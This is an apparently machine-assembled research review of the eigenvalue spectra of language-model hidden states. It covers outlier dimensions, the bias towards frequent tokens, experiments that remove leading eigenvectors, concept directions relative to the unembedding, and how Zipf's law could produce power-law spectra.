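Pythia and Qwen are less predictable, because a text may end at another token with massive activations, such as a full stop. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of texts, the value along the affected direction is 100 in those texts and 0 in the rest, and all other variance totals 1. The variance along that direction is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 99, or 99 per cent of the total. If every text ended in such a token with the same value, centring would remove that value. Two collections that differ only in how their texts end could therefore give very different middle-layer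 spectra for the same model.

In the final layer the problem should be much smaller, particularly after the final normalisation. For states recorded before that normalisation, a simple check is to recompute the spectrum without the longest 1 per cent of the vectors. If a spike disappears, it came from a few unusually long states. If it remains, it more likely comes from a difference among ordinary texts, which may lie in an outlier dimension or spread over many coordinates.

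## What do the outlying directions of the final layer encode?

The best-supported answer is that these directions encode token frequency, because some extreme values in the final layer raise the scores of very common tokens such as "the". But this evidence comes from experiments on single coordinates, and a coordinate that is large in every text need not produce a spike. There is much less evidence about the eigenvectors themselves.

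### Outlier dimensions and common tokens

The ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of the text in English Wikipedia, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). A common token is therefore the best guess when the context gives little information.

Macocco and colleagues tested whether outlier dimensions in the last layer produce this default. They gave the models the first 100 words of each of 50,000 WikiText fragments, and the correct answer was the first token of the 101st word. They defined outlier dimensions as those with extreme values for at least half of the texts, and set either these dimensions or all the others to zero.

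| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
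| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions therefore affect accuracy far more than random ones do, and zeroing them makes the models predict a wider range of tokens.

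Using only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts and "a" for another 5,015. Its accuracy was only 4.7 per cent, but "the" and "a" together are the correct answer only 7.5 per cent of the time. If one token is ten times as common in WikiText as another, the full model predicts it about 22 times as often. Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowers this ratio to about 5.5.

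### How the default works

If x is the final state and u is a token's row of the unembedding matrix, the token's logit splits exactly into two sums:

logit = (sum of xᵢuᵢ over outlier dimensions) + (sum of xᵢuᵢ over all other coordinates).

In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logits of common tokens such as "the" when the model predicts them. The other 5,084 coordinates together add about as much. The outlier dimensions favour "the" even when a different word fits better. When the model predicts "States", for example, they still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and much less to that of "States". The model predicts "States" because the other coordinates favour it over "the" by a larger margin.

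Zeroing the outlier dimensions produces more variety because it removes a boost that favors common words. Suppose these dimensions add 5 to the score of "the" and 1 to the score of a rarer word. If the other coordinates add 7 and 8, the totals are 12 and 9, and the model predicts "the". Without the outlier dimensions, the scores are 7 and 8, and the model predicts the rarer word. If the other coordinates instead add 4 and 12, the totals are 9 and 13, and the model predicts the rarer word with or without the outlier dimensions.

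Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term that the rest of the hidden state has to outweigh. In OLMo-2, these dimensions lower the logits of common tokens, but they lower those of other tokens more. This still favors common tokens, because only the differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities.

### Three models that deviate

OPT and Gemma have few outlier dimensions, and zeroing them has little effect. When only its four outlier dimensions are kept, OPT predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 texts, but those dimensions' contributions to that token's logit nearly cancel. The contributions nearly cancel in Gemma too. OPT and Gemma are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Sharing the matrix may make it harder to reserve a few output coordinates for frequency, because the same numbers also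 represent the input tokens, but two models are not enough to establish this.

StableLM deviates in another way, because zeroing its outlier dimensions makes it predict fewer distinct tokens and favour common ones more strongly. Zeroing them also lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, so these dimensions matter for prediction, but they don't push the model towards common tokens by default.

Pythia's training history also shows that the default of predicting frequent words doesn't require outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B already predicted words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often, though it had only one outlier dimension and zeroing it left accuracy unchanged. Zeroing the outlier dimensions began to lower accuracy noticeably only several thousand steps later, when the model had dozens of them.

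### Why this may not explain the spikes

If μ is the mean state and e is a text's deviation from it, a token's logit is

u · x = u · μ + u · e.

The term u · μ raises or lowers the token's score by the same amount for every text. Centring removes μ, so the frequency default could lie entirely in the mean and be absent from the spectrum.

Suppose a coordinate has mean 20 and standard deviation 1, and its entry in the unembedding row for "the" is 0.25. It adds 5 to the logit of "the" on average, and a change of one standard deviation shifts this by only 0.25. If all the other coordinates also have variance 1 and none are correlated, there is no spike. If the coordinate's standard deviation were 10, its average effect would be the same, but its variance of 100 would produce a clear spike. Zeroing the coordinate removes the average contribution of 5 in both cases, so a fall in accuracy does not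 show whether the coordinate produces a spike.

A better test would set each outlier dimension to its average value, which removes only the variation. If accuracy hardly changed, the model's default of predicting frequent tokens would come from these dimensions' averages. Macocco and colleagues report only the effect of zeroing. They find that the values of many outlier dimensions correlate with how common the predicted token is, so those dimensions do vary. But correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation, so even a dimension that barely varies can correlate strongly with token frequency.

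The variances of single coordinates provide some indirect evidence. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the centred last-layer states of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On average, the coordinate with the largest variance had about 9 per cent of the total (1 to 17 per cent across models), and the top five together had about 19 per cent. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 9 per cent is about 370 times the average share.

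When one coordinate accounts for 17 per cent of the variance, the first principal component must account for at least as much. But that component may combine many coordinates, and the coordinates with the largest variance may not be the ones with the largest typical values. The states also came from all token positions in 100 prompts, not only the last.

Chakraborty and colleagues also clipped the five coordinates with the largest variance at three standard deviations from their means. This didn't change the order of the models by effective rank or participation ratio. Clipping limits the influence of rare extreme values, but a normally distributed coordinate would keep 99.5 per cent of its variance, so the result doesn't show that these coordinates have little effect on the spectrum.

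None of the works discussed here compares outlier dimensions with the eigenvectors of the last-token covariance. The closest comparison is with the weight matrix of the last feed-forward component. In Pythia-12B, one of this matrix's leading output directions (its second left singular vector) has 43 unusually large entries, 25 of which correspond to outlier dimensions. The component can therefore change many outlier dimensions together. The weights alone don't determine whether this adds to the mean or to the variance, because that depends on the component's inputs.

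A direct check would be to square the entries of the first eigenvector and add up those at the outlier dimensions. For a random direction in Pythia-12B, the sum would be about 36/5,120, or 0.7 per cent. A sum near 100 per cent would mean that the spike lies almost entirely in the outlier dimensions.

### Earlier work on rogue dimensions

Researchers became interested in these coordinates while trying to explain why, in the last layer of GPT-2, even the states of unrelated words have cosine similarities close to 1. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how alike two vectors are. Researchers call such a space anisotropic because its vectors lie in a narrow cone.

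Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this crowding to a few coordinates they called "rogue dimensions". A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they measured how much each one contributed. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97 per cent of the average cosine between random tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, another early language model, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

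Some of these coordinates also varied greatly. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates still determined most of the differences between cosine similarities after the mean was subtracted. This is the best evidence that an outlier dimension can also be a direction of large variance, although the evidence comes from old models and includes every token position.

Another result suggests that the rogue dimensions and the leading eigenvectors overlapped only partly in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the coordinates brought last-layer cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity, but removing leading principal components hardly helped, however many they removed. If the rogue dimensions were simply the leading eigenvectors, the two treatments should have similar effects. However, standardising also rescales all the other coordinates, which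 could explain the difference.

Zeroing single rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. This need not contradict the later results, because Macocco and colleagues chose coordinates by a different rule and zeroed all of them at once. Zeroing a large coordinate can also have little effect if its unembedding entries are nearly equal for all tokens, since the coordinate then shifts every logit by about the same amount.

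*Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) plots word states along their first two principal components and colours the points by word frequency. Common and rare words separated in BERT and XLNet, but not in GPT-2 or ELECTRA. In XLNet's last layer, the first component accounted for 66.1 per cent of the variance.

This is the most direct evidence linking frequency to eigenvectors, but it is weak. The plots show the frequency of the word the model has just read, not of the token it will predict next. They cover only nouns, verbs and adjectives with several meanings, so they omit words such as "the". GPT-2, the model most like current language models, is one of the two that did not show the pattern.

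### The average state

If the mean hidden state encodes the model's default preference for frequent tokens, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix should give common tokens the highest scores. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports this result for an unusual model with only one layer. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all common, including the comma, "and", "the" and "in", and the rank correlation between score and token frequency across the vocabulary was 0.46. The top ten tokens for the average input embedding included none of these, so averaging the inputs does not by itself explain the result.

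This direction also persisted in a version of the model with a separate learned bias for each prediction, which could have produced the default instead. The mean state was only 6 per cent shorter in that version.

The paper also identifies the mean direction as the top principal component. A long mean vector would be enough to produce this if the states were not centred, but if they were, it would mean that the states vary most along that direction.

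Alignment between PC1 and the mean is not evidence that PC1 encodes frequency, especially in the middle layers, because it can arise for other reasons. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the two after centring. Massive activations can explain this, since a few enormous vectors pull both the mean and PC1 towards them.

### Position and punctuation

The rogue dimensions reported in 2021 often had distinctive values at the first position and at full stops. But position can't explain every extreme coordinate. According to *From Attention to Activation* (2024), in GPT-2 Medium the same coordinates are extreme at all positions, though most extreme at the first. The paper treats attention to the first token and these persistent outliers as separate phenomena.

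In the middle layers of eight models, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 17 to 26 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of token position, while random directions perpendicular to PC1 explained about 2 to 8 per cent. PC1 therefore contains some information about position, as one would expect when the first token has a massive activation.

In a last-token spectrum, position can create variance only if the texts differ in length. If every text has 512 tokens, all the states come from position 512. Punctuation can still create variance, because not every text ends with a full stop.

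### Uncertainty about the next token

A high-variance direction might instead distinguish texts with an obvious continuation from texts with many possible ones. The usual measure of this is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Hidden states do contain this information, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train a classifier to read uncertainty from them. But a classifier can use any direction, including one with very little variance, so its success doesn't show that a high-variance direction encodes uncertainty.

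In the middle layers, PC1 is a poor guide to uncertainty. Delisle and Tan found that it explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in entropy, whereas the full state explained 62 to 76 per cent. For surprisal (how improbable the actual next token was), PC1 explained 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 to 19 per cent in the two Gemma models, but no more than about 6 per cent in the other five. The figures for Llama and Gemma are probably higher because these models place a start marker before each text. PC1 separates the marker from other tokens, and the word after the marker is unusually hard to predict. This effect would not appear in last-token states.

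A final-layer test would need to measure how well each leading eigenvector predicts next-token entropy and separate this entropy from token frequency, because a model may give common tokens more probability when its entropy is high.

### Language, subject and answer classes

Any systematic difference between groups of texts can create a spike. If the mean states of two groups differ by the vector Δ and a fraction p of the texts belongs to one group, the difference adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If the groups are equally frequent, it adds ‖Δ‖²/4.

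Take again English and French texts whose means are 20 units apart, with variance 1 in every direction within each language. The model stays the same, and only the collection of texts changes:

| Share of French texts | Added variance | Population eigenvalue along Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 101 |
| 10% | 36 | 37 |
| 1% | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

With 4,096 dimensions and 15,000 texts, the BBP threshold is about 0.52, so the difference between the languages would not produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk at 0.1 per cent.

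The mix of texts can also determine which difference the first eigenvector captures. Suppose half of the texts are computer code and half are prose, with means 12 units apart in a direction perpendicular to Δ. This adds 36 to the variance in that direction. If 5 per cent of the texts are French, the language difference adds only 19 along Δ, so the first eigenvector separates code from prose, but if half are French, it separates the languages.

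A narrow set of prompts can create spikes in the same way. If the correct answers fall into K classes, the differences between the mean hidden states of the classes span at most K − 1 directions. A set of yes-or-no questions can therefore produce one spike of this kind, and addition problems grouped by the last digit of the answer can produce up to nine. These spikes depend on the choice of questions as much as on the model.

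Texts also form groups according to their last token. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculate a mean state for each vocabulary token at every layer. They can reproduce how these means change from layer to layer using only the input embeddings, the fixed weights and average attention patterns. Texts that end in different tokens can therefore have different mean states even apart from their meaning.

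This is a mathematical reason to expect language, subject and answer class to have an effect, but none of the works discussed here tests whether they account for the leading eigenvectors of final-layer, last-token states. The choice of data does affect real spectra. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a model's participation ratio could differ by up to a factor of three between two sets of instructions and WikiText. The ranking of models by this ratio was more stable, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 between data sets.

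Coordinates with extreme values need not contain the most linguistic structure. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how strongly the deepest layer of a 125-million-parameter language model reflected parts of speech. Rescaling every coordinate changed the measured effect only from 0.074 to 0.072, so the grammatical structure was not confined to a few coordinates with large values.

### How strong is each interpretation?

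A direction may correlate with a property that the model gets from elsewhere, so a correlation can't show that the model's predictions depend on that direction. Interventions can show what predictions depend on, for example by zeroing some coordinates. Only the frequency interpretation is supported by interventions on the final layer of several large models, and those interventions acted on coordinates rather than eigenvectors.

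| Rank | Interpretation | Intervention | Correlation or other evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default towards common tokens | Zeroing outlier dimensions supports it in five of eight models | Frequency separates words along leading components in two of four older models | Zeroing removes the mean as well as the variation |
| 2 | Common mean direction | Adding a separate output bonus hardly shortens the mean in a one-layer model | The mean state produces common tokens | Centring removes the mean |
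| 3 | Position or punctuation | Zeroing single rogue dimensions barely changes predictions | Extreme values at first tokens and full stops | Most evidence includes all positions |
| 4 | Uncertainty about the next token | None for final-layer eigenvectors | Weak correlation with PC1 in middle layers | No measurement for final-layer eigenvectors |
| 5 | Language, subject or answer class | None | Group differences must add variance | No measurement for final-layer eigenvectors |

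The table lists the interpretations in order of how much researchers have tested them, not how likely each is to explain a particular spike. In a collection with equal amounts of English and French, language could easily explain the largest eigenvalue, although it comes last.

The same direction could also have several interpretations. When a text gives few clues about the next token, the final state may stay close to the average state, and the model then predicts common tokens with high entropy. A direction that runs from such states to more specific ones would correlate with token frequency, uncertainty and distance from the mean. One could separate frequency from uncertainty by comparing texts with the same prediction entropy but predicted tokens of different frequency, and checking whether their final states still differ along that direction.

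## Is the information the model uses in the spikes or in the bulk?

Experiments only partly support researchers' common assumption that the spikes contain the information a model uses and the bulk is noise. General-purpose language models can't answer science questions from a few leading directions alone, and they answer about as well when those directions are removed. In a model trained for one narrow classification task, the leading directions can be enough to do the task.

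*RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption in a strong form by calling the directions beyond the noise edge "causal". A large variance along a direction doesn't establish that it is causal; for that, one has to change the hidden states along it and see whether the output changes.

### Removing and keeping the leading eigenvectors

Li and colleagues tested six models, either removing the 10 or 50 leading eigenvectors from the hidden states or keeping only those. If the columns of V are the chosen eigenvectors, keeping them replaces a state h with VVᵀh, and removing them replaces it with h − VVᵀh. They measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

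| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

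Removing the leading eigenvectors never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. Keeping only the top 10 reduced accuracy to below that of random guessing. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy of 15.5 per cent is probably too low to be due to chance, so the reduced model seems systematically biased towards wrong answers, perhaps because of their length or how common their words are.

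Removing the top eigenvectors discards far fewer directions than keeping only the top ones. In Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, removing the top 10 discards 10 directions, while keeping only the top 10 discards 2,038. Removing 10 random directions might be just as harmless, and keeping only 10 random ones just as harmful, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results show that the top 50 directions are not enough for SciQ and that the models can do without them, but they don't show that variance is a poor guide to importance.

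The results also don't show that the models rely on the bulk. In the earlier power-law example with 4,096 dimensions and 15,000 texts, 198 eigenvalues were above the noise edge. Removing 50 of them would leave 148 supposed spikes, which could account for all the remaining accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the full spectrum, though they call this analysis preliminary. A stronger test would remove everything above the edge in one run and everything below it in another.

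A direction can influence the intact model's output even if removing it makes no measurable difference, because another direction may contain the same information.

### Keeping only what lies beyond the noise edge

The compression method of Ettori and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its BERT histograms, takes the assumption literally. They trained a network with the architecture of BERT-base from scratch on three classification tasks: whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Once the network is accurate enough, the method works as follows:

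1. Run a tenth of the training data through the network and compute the covariance of one layer's activations.
2. Take the median eigenvalue as a first estimate of the noise variance, then adjust it until the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the histogram as closely as possible.
3. Keep the eigenvectors beyond the resulting edge, add a fixed linear layer that projects the activations onto them, and make the following layers correspondingly narrower.
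4. Retrain the narrower network on the task, partly to match the predictions it made before the cut, and repeat with the next layer.

This removed about 81 per cent of BERT-base's parameters, while average accuracy rose by 1.8 per cent. Ettori and colleagues instead report a 2 per cent loss in their abstract, but either way the smaller network did about as well as the original.

It probably kept far more than a few directions. Shrinking both sides of every weight matrix to 44 per cent of their length leaves 0.44² ≈ 19 per cent of the weights. For BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, that would mean keeping about 335 directions. The vocabulary table shrinks on only one side, so the true number may be lower, but it is likely to be in the hundreds.

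Ettori and colleagues also don't compare their method with keeping the same number of random directions before retraining. They do vary the noise threshold. Ettori reports that a low threshold removes less than 30 per cent of the parameters and hardly affects accuracy, while a threshold near the median removes 60 to 80 per cent and lowers accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. These results show how many directions the network needs, but not whether they must be the ones with the most variance.

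### Why both results can hold

The tasks differ widely in how much information they require. Each of the three classification tasks has two answers, so the decision depends on a single number, (u₁ − u₂) · h, where u₁ and u₂ are the output weights of the two classes. Training also pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance between them, as the difference between English and French texts did. Training on a narrow task can therefore turn the direction that decides the answer into a spike. SciQ's answers come from across the vocabulary, and no single direction separates them.

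Retraining also matters. Li and colleagues changed the hidden states of trained models without retraining them, so the weights could not adapt. Ettori and colleagues retrained the network each time they removed directions, which let it learn to do the task with the remaining ones.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) shows that removing directions from a network can reduce its accuracy much more if the network isn't retrained afterwards. A weight matrix scales its input by a different factor, called a singular value, along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's weight matrices, either before or after training the model on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they removed the values before this training, but fell sharply when they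 removed them afterwards. So if a network performs well after retraining, that doesn't show that the original network made no use of the removed directions.

### Small singular values in the weights

Staats and colleagues also divided the singular values of Pythia-410M's weight matrices into tenths and removed one tenth at a time, without retraining. Removing the largest tenth clearly damaged the model for every type of matrix. But in the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths.

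"Small" is relative here. Each feed-forward matrix connects 1,024 coordinates with 4,096. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest singular value is about

(1 − √(1/4)) / (1 + √(1/4)) = 1/3

of the largest, so setting it to zero is a substantial change. But the middle values are larger still, so their size alone can't explain why the smallest matter more.

Staats and colleagues then compared the weight directions with the eigenvectors of the covariance of each layer's input. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the directions with the largest and smallest singular values often had a cosine above 0.5 with some eigenvector. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a highest cosine of only about 0.1. Training apparently adjusted how strongly the matrix amplifies or weakens particular patterns in its input.

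This is good evidence against treating small singular values as noise, but we can infer little from it about small eigenvalues of the hidden states, because the comparison uses the best-matching eigenvector, regardless of its eigenvalue. A small singular value could belong to a direction in which the input varies greatly but which the trained matrix weakens.

### Why zeroing outlier dimensions does more harm

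Removing up to 50 leading eigenvectors hardly affected Li and colleagues' models. But when Macocco and colleagues zeroed outlier dimensions, next-token accuracy fell by 9 percentage points in Pythia-12B (36 dimensions) and 11 in OLMo-2-13B (24 dimensions). The two studies removed similar numbers of directions, so the number removed doesn't explain the difference.

The two experiments may have removed different things, because an outlier dimension that hardly varies between texts may contribute almost nothing to the leading eigenvectors.

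The treatment of the mean could matter even more. Zeroing a coordinate removes its average value along with its variation. With eigenvectors, one can keep the mean state μ and change only the deviation e, which gives

μ + e − VVᵀe.

Li and colleagues don't specify whether they set the hidden state's components along the chosen eigenvectors to zero or to their mean. If they set them to zero by projecting the whole state, they also removed any part of the mean that lay along those eigenvectors. That would remove a constant bonus for common tokens carried by that part of the mean, while setting the components to their mean would preserve it.

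Finally, a multiple-choice test can miss damage that a next-token test detects. Suppose an intervention lowers the logits of very common tokens by 4 and leaves all others unchanged. If the correct next token is "the" and its logit was 3 higher than a rarer word's, the model now gets it wrong. But its answer to a science question with the options "oxygen", "nitrogen", "helium" and "carbon" doesn't change, because the logits of all four stay the same. To separate these explanations, one could apply both interventions to the same model, with and without removing the mean, and run both tests each time.

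### Where concepts lie relative to the unembedding

Another approach is to look for the directions that correspond to known concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) did this in the final layer of 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used 27 concepts, such as a change of verb form or a translation from English to French, each defined by 4 to 228 pairs of words. It computed one direction per concept by averaging the differences between the hidden states of the paired words.

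They compared these directions with the eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix's second-moment matrix, not those of the feature covariance. The tokens' unembedding vectors have the largest squared components, on average, along the second-moment matrix's leading eigenvectors, so moving a hidden state along these eigenvectors tends to change the logits strongly.

Their score is zero if a concept direction's squared length is divided among the eigenvectors in proportion to their eigenvalues, positive if more of it lies along the leading eigenvectors, and negative if more lies along the trailing ones. The score was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.28. However, random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread evenly over all eigenvectors while the leading eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Relative to random directions, the average was only −0.08, and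 concept directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

Subtracting paired words could itself cause a negative score, since it cancels whatever the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore also used linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders, networks that break each hidden state down into a few active features, to find directions. These scored between −0.17 and −0.28, which is within the range for random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers' directions averaged −0.185 and random ones −0.175. These results are evidence that concepts don't favour the leading eigenvectors, but they don't confirm that concepts avoid them.

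The unembedding rows gave the opposite result. In four models, the average difference between the rows of paired words scored between +0.05 and +0.10, while random pairs of tokens scored between −0.07 and −0.12. So the rows for paired words differ along strong directions of the unembedding, while the hidden states for the same words differ mainly along weaker ones.

Such a weak direction can still have a large variance in the hidden states. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured the variance of the states themselves on 32 stories and reported that concept directions varied more across tokens than random directions did. The two results are compatible because they define a high-variance direction differently.

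Acharya and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise 13 parts of speech from the hidden states, using only the top or the bottom tenth of the unembedding's eigenvectors. The top tenth gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and lower accuracy in both Qwen 2.5 models. The bottom tenth accounts for only 1.5 to 2.6 per cent of the unembedding's variance, but it still gave an accuracy of 51 to 63 per cent. With all dimensions, accuracy was 78 to 86 per cent.

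Information that a classifier can read may not affect the model's output, so Acharya and colleagues also added parts of the concept directions to the hidden states. In four of five models, the part along the top tenth disrupted predictions more than the part along the bottom tenth. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the top part raised perplexity by 383 per cent at one strength, compared with 223 per cent for the bottom part. They decided which strengths to count only after running the experiment, so this evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

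### Variance is not the same as use

The effect of a direction on the choice between two tokens depends on how much the hidden states vary along it and on how differently the unembedding treats the two tokens there. Let w = u_A − u_B be the difference between the rows of tokens A and B. Across texts, the variance of the difference between their logits is

wᵀΣw = λ₁(w · v₁)² + λ₂(w · v₂)² + … ,

where the λ's and v's are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the feature covariance. A direction with a large eigenvalue contributes little to the choice if w has almost no component along it.

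Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates, x and y, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of x is 100 and that of y is 1, so x accounts for 99 per cent of the total. If the unembedding rows are (0.05, 2) for A and (−0.05, −2) for B, the difference between the logits is

0.1x + 4y.

The first term has a variance of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second has a variance of 16 × 1 = 16, so the low-variance direction accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the logit difference. If we remove x, the model makes the same choice as before in 92 per cent of texts. If we keep only x, it does so in 58 per cent, only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues' experiment shows the same pattern, though their results could also have other causes.

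*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) describes a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when the hidden state changes slightly. For a softmax output, this sensitivity along a unit vector v is the variance of u · v over the vocabulary, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the sensitivity is 4 along y and 0.0025 along x, so a small step along y matters 1,600 times as much as an equally long step along x. The variance of x is 100 times that of y, which makes the typical effect of y 16 times as large as that of x, in agreement with the calculation above.

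High variance can still be a reasonable first guess at importance. In the simplified language model of *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026), the best strategy with little data is to learn the vocabulary's high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones later. A low-variance direction can matter early, though, if it separates competing tokens.

The importance of a direction depends on which next tokens are likely, and these change from text to text. Suppose a third token, C, has the row (−0.45, 1.9). The difference between the logits of A and C is then 0.5x + 0.1y, whose terms have variances of 25 and 0.01. The choice between A and C depends almost entirely on x, the direction that hardly mattered for the choice between A and B.

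## How does training produce a few large eigenvalues and many small ones?

The three main explanations are that some words are far more common than others, that a model has to separate texts that continue differently, and that gradient descent strengthens some directions faster than others. Each produces large eigenvalues in a simplified model, but none of the works discussed here shows which of them produces the leading eigenvalues in the final layer of a real transformer.

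### Common words

In most languages, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* derives a power law for eigenvalues from this pattern. It assumes that the k-th most common token has probability pₖ proportional to k^(−α). It also assumes that the token embeddings vₖ have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, with dot products of at most about 1/√d, as expected for random directions in d dimensions.

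If we draw tokens from running text and look up their embeddings, the second-moment matrix is

S = p₁v₁v₁ᵀ + p₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Suppose first that the embeddings are exactly perpendicular. Then Svₖ = pₖvₖ, because every other term contains a dot product of zero. Each embedding is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is its token's probability, so the eigenvalues follow the same power law as the token probabilities. Subtracting the mean changes the eigenvalues only slightly, since the k-th eigenvalue then lies between pₖ and pₖ₊₁.

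A vocabulary is usually much larger than d, however, and only d vectors can be perpendicular to each other in d dimensions. The paper therefore bounds the error that small overlaps cause. No eigenvalue can differ from its token's probability by more than

√(sum of pᵢpⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j),

which is at most about 1/√d. This goes to zero as d grows, but at realistic sizes it is still large. With d = 4,096 it is 1.6 per cent. If α = 1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the most common token has a probability of 8.8 per cent and the sixth most common 1.5 per cent, so from the sixth eigenvalue on, the possible error is larger than the value itself.

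For truly random directions, the bound overstates the error, which is closer to 1/d, or 0.02 per cent, for the most common tokens. But having more tokens than dimensions still flattens the end of the spectrum. In the same example, the 45,904 tokens beyond rank 4,096 together have 22 per cent of the probability. Spread over 4,096 directions, they add about 0.000054 to each, more than the probability of any token ranked below about 1,600th. So even this explanation predicts a power law that levels off into a flatter bulk.

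But trained embeddings do not point in random directions. Related words have similar embeddings, and random directions would not produce the outliers in GPT-2's embedding matrix mentioned earlier.

The paper tests its theory on matrices from the feed-forward layers of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In one comparison, the sum of the squared singular values was 2.52 times the largest squared value, which therefore made up 40 per cent of the total. A power law over 768 dimensions would need α ≈ 1.5 to give that share, but word frequencies have an exponent near 1, so something besides word frequency must have enlarged the largest value. The test also doesn't cover final-layer states, which depend on the whole text and not only on the last token's embedding.

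### Texts with the same next token

The model has to predict the next token correctly from the final state, so texts that continue with the same token should have similar final states. If texts are grouped by their next token, the differences between the mean states of K groups span at most K − 1 directions, as with the answer classes discussed earlier. Those directions may or may not become spikes.

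When hidden states form a few groups according to the next token, the differences between the group means produce a few large eigenvalues. Suppose there are 10 equally common next tokens, each group's mean is 10 units from the overall mean, and the variance within groups is 1 in every direction. If the means are equally far apart, their total variance of 100 divides evenly over nine directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance then has nine spikes with eigenvalues of 12.1 and a bulk of 4,087 eigenvalues of 1.

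With 50,000 equally common next tokens, the group means can spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. The same variance of 100 then adds only 0.024 to each, so every eigenvalue is about 1.024 and there is no spike.

When token frequencies are unequal, this model has a bulk and large eigenvalues but no gap between them. If the means of the common tokens are perpendicular and 10 units long, the k-th token adds about 100pₖ to the variance along the direction of its mean. Under Zipf's law with α = 1, this is 8.8 for the first token, 4.4 for the second and 2.9 for the third. With 15,000 texts, about 16 of these directions would exceed the BBP threshold of 0.52. With 150,000 texts, the threshold falls to 0.17 and about 50 would exceed it.

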